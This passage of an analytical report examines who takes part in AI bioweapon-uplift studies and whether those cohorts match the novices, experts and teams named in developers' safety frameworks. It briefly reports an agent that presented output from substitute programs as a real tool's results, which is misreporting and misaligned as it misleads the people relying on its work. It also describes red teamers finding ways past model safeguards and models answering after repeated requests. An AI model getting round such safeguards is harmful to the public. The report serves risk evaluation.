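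Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over internet access alone. This matters less for Beam, because an internet-only group could not have scored below zero, so Beam's average uplift in this sample was at most 0.4 points.

The conclusion is harder to defend for Kimi K3, because one of the ten non-scientists wrote a plan that earned 56 points. This person may have had relevant knowledge that the recruitment criteria missed, or may have been especially good at questioning the model. The sample is also too small to rule out rare successes with Beam. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, about 35% of ten-person groups would include nobody who wrote one.

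Kimi K3 is a suitable baseline for Reflection's trial under the company's own safety framework, where the test is whether a release adds risk beyond that of comparable open-weight models. It is not a suitable baseline under OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework, because both companies measure assistance against the tools of earlier years. Reflection's trial could show no difference between two models that are equally dangerous by that standard.

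The many scores of zero may be due to the participants as much as the models. Beam on its own answered 61% of a set of questions about human pathogens correctly, compared with about 31% for experts, so it had a lot of relevant knowledge. People without scientific training may not have known what to ask for or how to turn the answers into a plan. Someone with a biology degree might have scored well above zero with the same model.

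Refusals could also explain some of the zeros. Reflection doesn't say whether participants used helpful-only versions of the models. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If the versions in the trial behaved similarly, refusals could explain Beam's lower average.

People without a scientific education can still benefit from a model, as Zhang and colleagues' non-STEM cohort did. But that cohort answered separate questions and probably had more experience with language models than Reflection's participants, who had to produce a complete plan. Reflection's result is therefore better evidence about non-scientists who plan alone than about novices in general.

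### Matching the novices to the frameworks

Developers don't always explain in their public warnings what they mean by "novice". In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as a High-capability model because it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" (Semafor, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, 2025). Under OpenAI's framework, that novice has a basic relevant technical background. The biology students in Active Site's trial fit this description, but the film graduate in Zhang and colleagues' study does not.

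No framework phrase specifically describes people without technical education. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" comes closest because it sets no lower limit on expertise. In the table below, each cohort's closest match is based on the frameworks' wording, not on the entry rules developers later used.

| Cohort | Who counted as a novice | Closest framework phrase | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
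| Hong and colleagues | No more than two weeks of experience in certain laboratory techniques | Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" (CB-1); for the biology students, also OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background" (High) | At most 22 of 153 had the degree in Anthropic's example |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | National laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience | Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" | Unknown education, possibly including doctorates in other sciences |
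| Zhang and colleagues, non-STEM cohort | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments, with a background outside STEM | Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" | Some had studied computing, and some may have tested models professionally |
| Zhang and colleagues, STEM cohort | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments, with a STEM background and Python skills | Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" (CB-1) | CB-1 does not require programming |
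| Reflection's Beam trial | Non-STEM background and no education beyond undergraduate level | Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" | Less technical education than OpenAI's or Anthropic's phrase describes |

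## When do experts stand in for the actor?

Experts do most of the human testing behind developers' decisions about biological risk, even when the actor named in the threshold is a novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one test with novices, but that test checked the product's safeguards and was not part of the evidence on whether the model had reached the High threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold names people with advanced training, so experts are suitable participants for testing it. But the CB-2 actor is a well-funded team, and a single biologist has only part of a team's knowledge.

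### Judging, imitating and representing the actor

Companies use the term "expert red teaming" for several kinds of work, and an expert's result means something different in each.

Some experts act as judges who question a model, read its answers and estimate how much it would help someone else. They can judge whether an answer is correct better than they can predict what a beginner would do with it. Even a virologist who has taught many beginners may not know how they would do without her, because they could ask her for help when they got stuck.

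Other experts play the part of a novice attacker and try to get as much harmful information as they can. This shows what a persistent user could extract, and it probably sets an upper limit for novices, because an expert knows which questions to ask and notices when an answer is incomplete. If virologists get nothing useful, a novice probably won't either, though a novice might still fail where virologists succeed. The limit is less reliable when the main obstacle is the model's safeguards, since getting past those depends more on skill with language models than on knowledge of biology.

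Experts can also stand in for the actor when the threshold names experts. They then work at their own skill level, so nobody has to guess at another person's abilities. Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing them with a control group of similar experts.

It is not always clear which actor an expert stands in for. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent covers novices who create known biological threats, as in the High threshold, and experts who create, modify or deploy known threats. These experts fit neither of OpenAI's thresholds, because High concerns novices and Critical concerns novel threats. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a biologist with a PhD who tries to defeat the safeguards is imitating the novice or representing the expert.

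### OpenAI's cohorts since 2024

OpenAI's August 2024 test of GPT-4o included experts and novices, and OpenAI rated the model's biological risk Low. The table lists the biology cohorts in OpenAI's cards for the later models ChatGPT agent (July 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Signature Science is a firm that does national security work in the life sciences.

| Model | Cohort | Qualifications | Task | Use in the High decision |
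|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 7 experts | Backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity | Try out a helpful-only model for 3 to 5 hours and rate its uplift for different users | Capability evidence |
| ChatGPT agent | 8 SecureBio staff | PhDs for 2 virologists, no details for the rest | Put test questions to a helpful-only model and probe it by hand | Capability evidence |
| ChatGPT agent | Signature Science experts, no number | Specialists in biosecurity and chemistry | Judge the model's help with novel threats | Evidence on Critical instead |
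| ChatGPT agent | 16 red teamers | Biosafety-relevant PhDs | Try to get harmful information past the safeguards | None |
| ChatGPT agent | About 86 novices | STEM backgrounds outside biology, or red-teaming experience without a biosafety background | Take quizzes with and without the product | None |
| GPT-5 | Red teamers, no number | PhD holders and PhD students | Compare the safety of GPT-5 with that of an older model | None |
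| GPT-5 | Red teamers, no number | No details | Extract the fullest possible answers on ten topics | None |
| GPT-5 | 19 red teamers | PhDs in biological fields | Look for ways past the safeguards | None |
| GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio staff, no number | No details | Run automated tests and probe the models by hand | Capability evidence |

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and the new one was somewhat better, so the company chose the High classification as a precaution against small steps adding up to a large one.

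The seven experts came closest to addressing the threshold, because OpenAI asked them how much the agent would help users with different levels of expertise. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skill and judgement, and the model made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. OpenAI published their average rating of the agent's success on the tasks they tried, about 7.7 out of 10, but no scores for the uplift they expected, which is what a novice threshold concerns.

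### The one test with novices

OpenAI ran the novice test in two waves. It first tried out the method on red teamers who were experts at questioning models but had no background in biosafety. For the second wave, a vendor supplied contractors with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology. All of them spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two one-hour quizzes on different biological threats, one with search engines but no language model, and one with the agent.

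OpenAI reports 86 quiz results without the agent and 81 with it, but does not report the number of participants. These counts suggest about 86 people took part, far more than in any of the expert cohorts whose size is known.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One quiz | 44.7% (38 results) | 50.5% (48 results) |
| The other quiz | 37.8% (48 results) | 36.9% (33 results) |

OpenAI tested whether the gain exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect, and found no sign that it did on either quiz, though a smaller gain remains possible. Judging by the published margins of error, the 5.8-point rise on one quiz is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

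The contractors fit Anthropic's CB-1 threshold better than OpenAI's own, which calls for a *relevant* technical background. They also used the product with its safeguards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the underlying model could have done for them. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to give dozens of contractors a model without refusals. That is a good reason to prefer a few vetted experts, but it means the capability threshold for novices is not tested on novices.

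### PhDs as a yardstick

OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates, again without definitive evidence about novices. In its three bioweapons campaigns, 19 biologists tested the safeguards and reported 46 potential ways past them in about 380 hours of work. OpenAI considered the information in three of the reports specific enough to be of practical use, and thought its monitoring system would have blocked all three. It had chosen about half of the biologists for their experience in computational biology and asked them to use the model to speed up work with biological design tools. This group was a closer match for expert attackers than for novices, since few novices could use such tools productively.

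The High decision for Astra relies mainly on comparing the model with experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge that the model takes alone, each with a pass mark based on experts' scores. OpenAI also reports an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers, so that refusals don't make the model look less capable than it is.

| Test | Experts behind the pass mark | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, adjusted |
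|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of wet-lab experience | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | No details | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests on the adjusted scores. It passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI gave it credit for about 16 refused or incomplete answers out of 60. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative. Giving credit for refusals makes sense as a precaution, but the tests compare Astra with experts and don't measure what a novice could do with it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often scored well below the models alone.

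OpenAI seems aware of this gap. It says it also draws on previous wet-lab uplift studies and that further studies of this kind may change its conclusion, but it doesn't describe who took part in the previous studies.

OpenAI's Critical threshold names an expert, but in the four current tests for it, the model, Astra, works alone to predict experimental results in protein and virus biology. OpenAI surveyed 14 experts to help set the pass marks for the three newest tests. Astra missed all four marks, scoring 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 on one test and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. An expert might achieve more with Astra than it does alone, by discarding its bad ideas and developing the good ones, but these tests would not measure that.

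### Anthropic's evidence on CB-2

A good test of CB-2 needs recent PhDs to stand in for the well-resourced team, and world-leading specialists to show the level of expertise the model would have to replace.

Anthropic ran a trial in which participants used Claude Mythos Preview to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. According to the online summary *Section 2*, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Looking for both is reasonable, because a strong team may write a workable plan with little help, and a weak planner may improve a great deal and still have no chance. But this approach could miss a case where the model raised a capable team's chance of success from 20% to 35%. A grader might not consider the uplift high or success likely, yet the added risk could be considerable.

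Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with specialists on a task that involved predicting how biological sequences behave. The model's average result was above the 75th percentile of people from the top of the US labour market in machine learning for biology, and it was the first model to come close to the leading experts. The comparison matches the wording of CB-2 well, but it covers only one of the specialisms a weapons project would need.

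In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was still below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Both can be true under the revised wording of CB-2, because a model can help such a team a great deal without replacing the rare specialist.

The trial with PhD chemists is the most direct human evidence in the June card. The chemists are decent stand-ins for members of the CB-2 team, whose training the policy describes in much the same way.

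Trials of trained people also need to measure speed. A model may enable a novice to do a task they otherwise couldn't, but it may only help an expert do it faster. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop weapons, but was uncertain how much it might accelerate people who already have the expertise. A trial that scores finished plans at a fixed deadline could miss much of that acceleration. Recording how long each participant takes to reach a given standard would capture it better.

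### Can one biologist represent a team?

One biologist with a PhD can stand in for a member of the CB-2 team, but probably not for the whole team. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while choosing the experts' most common answer to each question scored 80%. A team may do even better than this, because the one person who knows the answer to a specialised question can be outvoted, whereas colleagues who discuss the question would probably defer to her.

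Individual experts score poorly even on questions close to their own subjects. SecureBio chose questions to suit each expert, and the experts averaged 22.6% on its virology test, 30.8% on one about human pathogens and 32.4% on one about molecular biology. GPT-5 scored 41.4%, 53.7% and 48.0% on the same tests. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in a post on biological risk, where Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on the virology test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. A model with this breadth gives a lone biologist much of the help that colleagues from other fields would, so she may gain more from it, relative to her starting point, than a team would.

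Suppose a project has three stages, each in a different specialism, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Without a model, a biologist has a 60% chance of completing the stage in her own field and a 10% chance of completing each of the others. With a model, her chances are 80% and 40%. These numbers are invented.

| | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Gain |
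|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biologist | 0.6% | 12.8% | 21 times | 12 percentage points |
| A team with a specialist for each stage | 21.6% | 51.2% | 2.4 times | 30 percentage points |

The model multiplies the lone biologist's chance of success many times over, but it adds more than twice as many percentage points to the team's. A developer that tested only individuals could therefore overestimate the relative uplift for a team and underestimate the added danger. The size of the gap depends on the numbers used, but whenever a project needs several specialisms, results for one person are an unreliable guide to results for a group.

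A trial with small teams of recent PhDs from different fields would match CB-2 more closely. Some teams would work alone, some with the model and some with a leading specialist. If the teams with the model did about as well as those with the specialist, that would be direct evidence that the model can take the specialist's place. Such a trial would be expensive and would expose the participants to a lot of dangerous knowledge.

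### The review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2. They agreed that it probably had not. Their main criticism was that the conclusion depended too much on slow, subjective assessments by a few people. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in these tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

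A panel of three can easily miss a minority opinion. If one in four qualified chemists would have judged the model dangerous enough to cross the threshold, a random panel of three would include none of them 42% of the time. With ten chemists, that falls to about 6%. The three chemists may well have been right, but a panel that small can't show how much experts in the field disagree.

The reviewers also expect this kind of testing to become impractical as models improve faster and developers have less time before each release. They want new automated tests aimed at the hardest steps in a weapons project, and note that Anthropic appeared to have introduced none for CB-2 since 28 May. But automated tests need a fair human comparison too. On one sequence design task, people had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text). The reviewers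 estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. At the prices they quote, $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, the ratio would be 6 to 15 times if people used all their time, though this ignores the cost of the model's computing hardware. Either way, the model might have done better with a larger budget.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outside organisations a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks. The omission is more striking because Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, seven months earlier, had a section on joint red teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI has used SecureBio as an outside assessor for several models. SecureBio says in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*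 that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full capabilities, but that SecureBio kept control of its own methods. An outside assessor could at least see who the three chemists were, what they had been asked and whether they had disagreed, although the sample would still be small.

### What experts notice and what they miss

Experts are valuable because they recognise subtle errors. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design tool, the agent failed to run it, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's. SecureBio's staff noticed, but a novice could easily have accepted the results and reported that the model had been a great help. A survey of novices could therefore have recorded uplift where there was none.

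Testing a dangerous model safely is also easier with experts. A developer can check the backgrounds of seven specialists much more thoroughly than those of 86 contractors, and the specialists already know much of what the model might reveal. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it chose who could use the helpful-only model in its 2024 study.

Few people are suitable for this work, so the same people often take part again. All 16 PhDs who tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards had taken part in earlier biosafety exercises for OpenAI, as had many of the 19 who tested GPT-5. Experience makes them better at finding weaknesses, but relying on the same people gives a few dozen experts a large influence on several decisions, and they may share the same assumptions about how an attack would unfold.

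A more serious problem for a novice threshold is that experts fill in missing steps without noticing. If a model leaves out a routine precaution, a virologist will take it for granted and may rate the answer as complete, while a beginner would follow the instructions as written and fail. Experts can also underestimate beginners. Someone who spent years learning a technique may assume that everyone needs years, but many of the novices in Active Site's laboratory managed cell culture with only the internet. Yet the study's designers had greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks. Because even well-informed people can be wrong in both directions, a developer can't correct for the bias by simply raising or lowering the experts' ratings.

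Developers could measure this bias with little extra work. OpenAI had seven experts rate ChatGPT agent's usefulness and dozens of novices take quizzes with it. If the experts had tried the version with safeguards and predicted the novices' quiz scores, OpenAI would have learned how far to trust the experts' judgement on questions too dangerous to put to novices.

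## Do participants match the actor's money, time, team and intent?

Studies mostly select participants for education and experience, so they have to represent the threshold actor's money, colleagues, time and motives in some other way. Organisers can actually provide an attribute, for example by forming teams or supplying a laboratory, or they can describe it in the scenario. If they do neither, it depends on the study's schedule and budget.

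### Money and equipment

Google DeepMind's thresholds for CBRN weapons are hard to turn into a rule for who can take part in a study because they describe the actor by resources. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for these weapons, one for severe harm and a new, lower one for significant harm. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, both levels cover models that could enable "low- to medium-resourced actors" to pose a material risk of an attack.

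Recruiting participants by wealth would do little to match an actor's money. A rich participant in a six-hour planning exercise has no advantage over a poor one, because neither spends anything. An attacker uses money to buy equipment, materials, skilled labour and time away from a job. A study designer would therefore have to decide what a medium-resourced actor could buy and provide it to participants.

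The study designer also needs to set a budget. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate STEM degree. Amazon's study gave its lone attacker a hypothetical budget of $7,500 and its nuclear smuggler one of $75,000, but their tasks also differed, so the results don't show what effect the extra money had. To find that out, a study would have to set the same task with both budgets.

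An actor's budget means little unless the scenario also specifies what the actor already has. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, puts the marginal cost for a university laboratory to recreate one dangerous virus at as little as $100,000. The university already has the building, instruments and staff, and an actor without them would need far more money.

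Hypothetical budgets can also make it too easy to replace skill with money. One team in the RAND study planned to outsource a difficult biological stage, and its plan scored highest of the 12 plans from the study's standard teams. The graders could consider whether a supplier would agree to do the work, but the team never had to find one.

Wet-lab studies supply real equipment, often more than the actor would have. Active Site's novices had little skill but worked in a fully equipped laboratory. This was a sensible way to isolate practical skill, but it didn't measure how much a model might help someone obtain equipment or manage without it. A study could measure some of that help by giving participants a real budget for a harmless procedure and letting them choose what to buy.

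A fixed budget also hides savings. The Frontier Model Forum describes the threshold shared by many developers as a meaningful cut in the expertise, resources *or* time that low-skill actors need. If a model let someone do for $3,000 what would otherwise cost $7,500, graders who only checked that the plan stayed within budget would score both plans the same. They would have to record each plan's cost to notice the difference.

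When Google DeepMind describes how it assesses a model, it mentions tests of the model, expert assessments and external evaluations, but not people recruited to stand in for the actor. It does try to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would probably add. An attacker would also have to pay for these, and a developer can include them in its tests without recruiting anyone.

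### RAND's teams of three

RAND's 2024 study is still one of the few to test teams with a mix of skills. Its participants used two unnamed language models from summer 2023, so the results are of historical interest only, but the way RAND put the teams together is still a useful example for testing an actor that consists of several people.

Mouton and colleagues organised researchers into 15 "cells" of three. Each cell played a non-state attacker in one of four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, or a private military company. The scenario set the attacker's aims and resources.

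| Type of cell | Number | Skills | Viability score (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, internet only | 4 | Suggested mix: one strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with language-model experience | 2.99 to 4.32, average 3.52 |
| Red, internet and a model | 8 | Same as above | 1.98 to 5.11, average 3.30 |
| Crimson, internet and a model | 2 | Operational experience, but little experience of biology or language models | 1.25 and 2.12 |
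| Black, internet and a model | 1 | Great experience with language models, but none of biology or operations | 5.24 |

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans. The viability score is the geometric mean of a plan's biological score *B* and operational score *O*:

viability = √(*B* × *O*)

A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology has a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. This scoring suits a project that needs both parts to work. It also suits a test of teams, because a team can't make up for a serious gap in its skills with strength elsewhere.

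The red cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues cite this p-value alongside the total of 15 cells, but it covers only the 12 red ones.

With only twelve plans, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Based on the published scores, the 95% interval for the effect of a model runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists the sample size as 45, which is the number of people, but each team produced only one plan, so there were 15 results. The same people working alone would have produced 45. Getting fewer results from the same number of people is probably a large part of why so few studies use teams.

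The models also refused many requests, and most of the cells that used a model complained about this. The result therefore applies to the models with their safeguards on, and is weaker evidence of what they could have done without refusals.

The three crimson and black cells all had a model, so RAND had nothing to compare them with and could not measure uplift for either type. All three worked on the same scenario, but their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to affect the result more than access to a model did.

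The black cell's first place is uncertain. It finished later than the others, and only four specialists graded its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best red cell, though still well above the other cells in its scenario. Mouton and colleagues attributed the black cell's strong biological score to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model, and none of the entry rules described so far selects for that diligence. Nobody in the cell had a background in biology, so a designer who selected participants by education would have expected it to do badly.

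### Meta's pairs and staff volunteers

Meta's uplift study of its Llama 3 models gave two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, software for calculations and a ready-made collection of hundreds of scientific papers.

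Specialists graded the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift. Meta says it used a preliminary study to check that its sample was large enough, but it doesn't report the number of pairs or their scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed. Meta mentions separate analyses for each model and type of weapon but none for each skill level, so readers also can't tell whether the untrained pairs gained anything.

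Meta's pairs represent a group less well than RAND's cells do. People who plan something difficult together often look for partners who know what they don't. RAND imitated this by mixing skills within a cell, while Meta matched people of the same level. Two untrained people can share the work and catch each other's mistakes, but they would need the model for the biology. A pair of novices may therefore gain more from the model than a novice who already has a biologist as a partner.

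Meta's cyber study, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), tested 62 employees who worked alone. Half were experts in offensive security, meaning they had experience attacking systems to test them. Meta classed the rest as novices, whatever their jobs, but every participant had to be familiar with a technical command-line system. Each person spent an hour on one hacking exercise with only a search engine, then an hour on a similar exercise with both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3.

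In Meta's study, the novices completed 32 stages without the model and 39 with it, while the experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). Participants always worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved through practice. Meta acknowledges that its employees may not be typical of novice or expert attackers, and a software engineer at a large technology company is certainly an unusual novice.

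More recent studies, including Amazon's and Active Site's, have mostly tested individuals, so the best-known evidence on teams is about models that are two or three years old. Yet Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold refers to a team, and its CB-1 threshold includes groups.

### Hours and months

A real attacker could spend months or years on a project. Most planning trials allow participants a few hours or days.

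| Study | People working together | Time allowed | Most working hours per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's cyber study (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*) | 1 | 1 hour with the model and 1 hour without | 1 |
| Amazon's planning trial (Gupta and colleagues) | 1 | 6 hours, plus 4 for the crossover group | 10 |
| Meta's planning trial (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 2 | 6 hours | 12 |
| Biology questions and computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 13 |
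| Active Site's wet-lab study | 1 | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | 156 |
| RAND's planning trial (Mouton and colleagues) | 3 | Up to 80 hours each over 7 weeks | 240 |

RAND gave each cell 20 times as many working hours as Meta gave each pair. RAND's participants also had seven weeks, so they had time to think between sessions and to drop an approach that wasn't working.

In a short study, a model that only saves time can appear to increase ability. Suppose a person needs 20 hours to reach a certain standard with the internet and 5 hours with a model. A six-hour study would show a large uplift, while an 80-hour study would show none. Which result matters depends on how much of the project the model speeds up. An attacker with a year to spare gains very little if the model saves 15 hours once. But if it makes every stage four times as fast, a year's work takes three months, and the police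 have much less time to notice.

Some participants' experience fits this pattern. One RAND cell said its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't already in the literature. At Los Alamos, the group with the model initially led by two successes, but by only one after Romero-Severson and colleagues let people try again, according to the study's own totals. The groups were so small that this is at most weak evidence that extra time narrows the gap.

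More time could also increase uplift. People learn to ask better questions, and they can try the model's advice, see what fails and go back for help. A six-hour planning exercise is too short for this, so it may understate how useful a model is to someone who uses it every day for months. But long use also has drawbacks. One RAND cell found that it had to check more of the model's claims as time went on.

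Very short sessions can hide what participants would have achieved with more time. None of the novices in Meta's cyber study completed the whole exercise within the hour, with or without the model, though users of the training platform had rated both exercises as easy. Some might have finished if they had been given a day. Meta did record how long each stage took, and the novices who reached the same stages in both sessions were about nine minutes faster with the model.

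The best length for a study of a framework's actor depends on how the threshold treats time. Under the Frontier Model Forum's description, a reduction in time is itself uplift, so a study of that threshold should record speed even if everyone eventually succeeds. If a threshold depends only on whether someone can produce a weapon, the study should be longer, to give the control group a fair chance to catch up.

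### Role-play

The scenario in a planning trial can specify what the attacker wants and what he would accept, which affects choices such as whether to aim for a larger or a more reliable attack. Amazon's one-page profiles and RAND's four scenarios both did this. Giving participants the same goal also makes their plans easier to compare.

But a profile can't give a participant the attacker's commitment. A real attacker may risk illness or arrest and carry on after months of failure. Participants can write that their character would do so without risking or enduring any of this themselves. They also follow the study's rules. RAND's cells could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English, and a real group would have ignored all three rules.

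One of RAND's internet-only cells used the first page of its plan to dispute its scenario's premise. It had the lowest viability score of the four, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Its reluctance may have affected the main result, because in such a small study one unconvincing performance can change the estimate by more than the measured effect. Overall, the cells with a model scored 0.22 points below those without, but the gap grows to almost 0.6 points if that scenario is left out.

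Intent matters most when the model's safeguards are on. Some RAND cells gave up on a model that kept refusing and went back to a search engine, while another found that it would answer after four or five attempts. A determined attacker would presumably keep trying or find a different model. A helpful-only model doesn't refuse, so the participants' lack of malice affects the result much less. This is a good reason to use helpful-only models for measuring capability, apart from the wording of the frameworks.

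Determination also matters more in a long wet-lab study than in a planning exercise that lasts an afternoon. A participant who loses interest after the third failed experiment can quit, and the study records a failure where a committed person might have succeeded.

Real attackers are not necessarily more capable than volunteers. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 attacks in a database covering about 50 years, and they killed an average of 0.25 people each. People who enrol in an uplift study have shown that they can follow instructions and turn up on time, so they may well be better organised than many people who would like to carry out a biological attack.

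### Consent, pay and background checks

Uplift studies have to screen participants because participants may receive dangerous information or a model that doesn't refuse requests. Participants must know what they are agreeing to and be free to stop. Criminal record checks reduce the chance of training a future attacker, and confidentiality agreements limit how far participants spread what they learn. OpenAI used all of these safeguards in 2024, along with a citizenship or residency rule, which probably also made it easier to comply with US controls on sharing sensitive technology with foreigners. Paying participants compensates them for their time and lets people who couldn't afford to volunteer join a study that lasts several weeks.

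Each of these rules makes the cohort less like a group of malicious actors. Meta's cyber study had no criminal record check, but its pool still shrank from 141 volunteers to 62 who completed both parts. Of the volunteers, 97 were eligible as full-time staff in an approved country with the necessary computer skills, and 85 had a session booked. Those who finished were interested enough to spend two and a half hours on the exercise.

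A difference between participants and the actor matters for measuring capability if it changes how much the model helps. Excluding people with criminal records should make little difference to the technical results, because a record is unlikely to affect whether someone can follow an explanation of cell culture. The exclusion could matter more for operational parts of a plan, such as avoiding the police, because someone with criminal experience may already know what a law-abiding student would have to ask the model. Gupta and colleagues found that a model's effects on technical and operational quality often differed, and they consider operational help more important in nuclear smuggling than in chemical or biological attacks. Results from participants with clean records are therefore most likely to be misleading in the smuggling scenario.

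Citizenship rules could affect a study's technical results by excluding people who read English poorly. A model can translate and explain scientific papers for them, so they may gain more from it than native speakers would. A study limited to US citizens and residents would miss much of this gain, as would one that excludes sources in other languages. A developer whose model is available worldwide has good reason to include people who work mainly in another language, if it can vet them properly.

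The effect of pay is harder to predict. An hourly wage rewards attendance, so participants have little reason to read a tenth paper late in the afternoon. If the model does that reading for them, they may gain more than a committed attacker who would have read the paper anyway. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports that novices found the work less mentally tiring with the model, the only survey result that was statistically significant after correction. But paid participants may also accept the model's first answer when a more determined person would question it. Organisers could bring participants' effort closer to an attacker's, without requiring malicious intent, by offering a bonus for good results.

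People also behave differently when someone is watching. One participant in Meta's study was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete text, and the waiting slowed their work. Organisers can't safely stop monitoring people using an unrestricted model, but they can tell participants to use it as they would at home.

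## How far can a mismatch change the result, and can a reader detect it?

A mismatch between participants and the threshold actor changes the measured uplift only if the two would gain different amounts from the model. If everyone gains 10 points, recruitment doesn't affect the result. But if gains vary with training, the result depends on the mix of participants, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

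### Calculating the error

Divide the participants into groups by skill. Let *u* be a group's average uplift and *s* its share of the study's participants. The study's average uplift is

study's uplift = Σ (*s* × *u*)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The threshold actor also covers a range of people. If *a* is a group's share of those people, the figure the developer wants is Σ (*a* × *u*). Subtracting this from the study's uplift gives

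error = Σ ((*s* − *a*) × *u*)

The results of OpenAI's 2024 study can serve as an example. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among experts and by 0.25 among students. OpenAI reported the cohorts separately, but suppose it had published only one average for all 100 participants. Half of them were experts, so the average would have been

(0.5 × 0.88) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.565 points

If the threshold actor is a student, the right figure is 0.25 points, and the error is

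(0.5 − 0) × 0.88 + (0.5 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.315 points

Averaging the two groups together would have made GPT-4 look more than twice as helpful to students as it was in their own results. On the completeness score, students gained 0.41 and the other group gained 0.82, so the combined average would have been 1.5 times the students' gain.

Neither cohort's gain was statistically significant after OpenAI's correction, and the cohorts used different versions of GPT-4. Chance and refusals may therefore explain much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.25. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but it is poor evidence of how training affects uplift.

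With two groups, the error is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in uplifts, here 0.5 × 0.63, so a small mismatch changes the average little. If a fifth of the participants were too skilled and gained 0.63 points more than the rest, the average would be off by about 0.13. A reader can put an upper limit on the error by knowing roughly how many participants fall outside the target group and guessing the largest plausible gap in uplift between the groups.

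The same arithmetic applies within a cohort. OpenAI's student cohort was more educated than intended, but nobody outside the project knows by how much. If half of the students had already finished a degree, the published average gain of 0.25 points could mean that these graduates gained nothing from GPT-4 and the others gained 0.5 points. It could also mean that the graduates gained 0.88 points, as the experts did, and the others lost 0.38.

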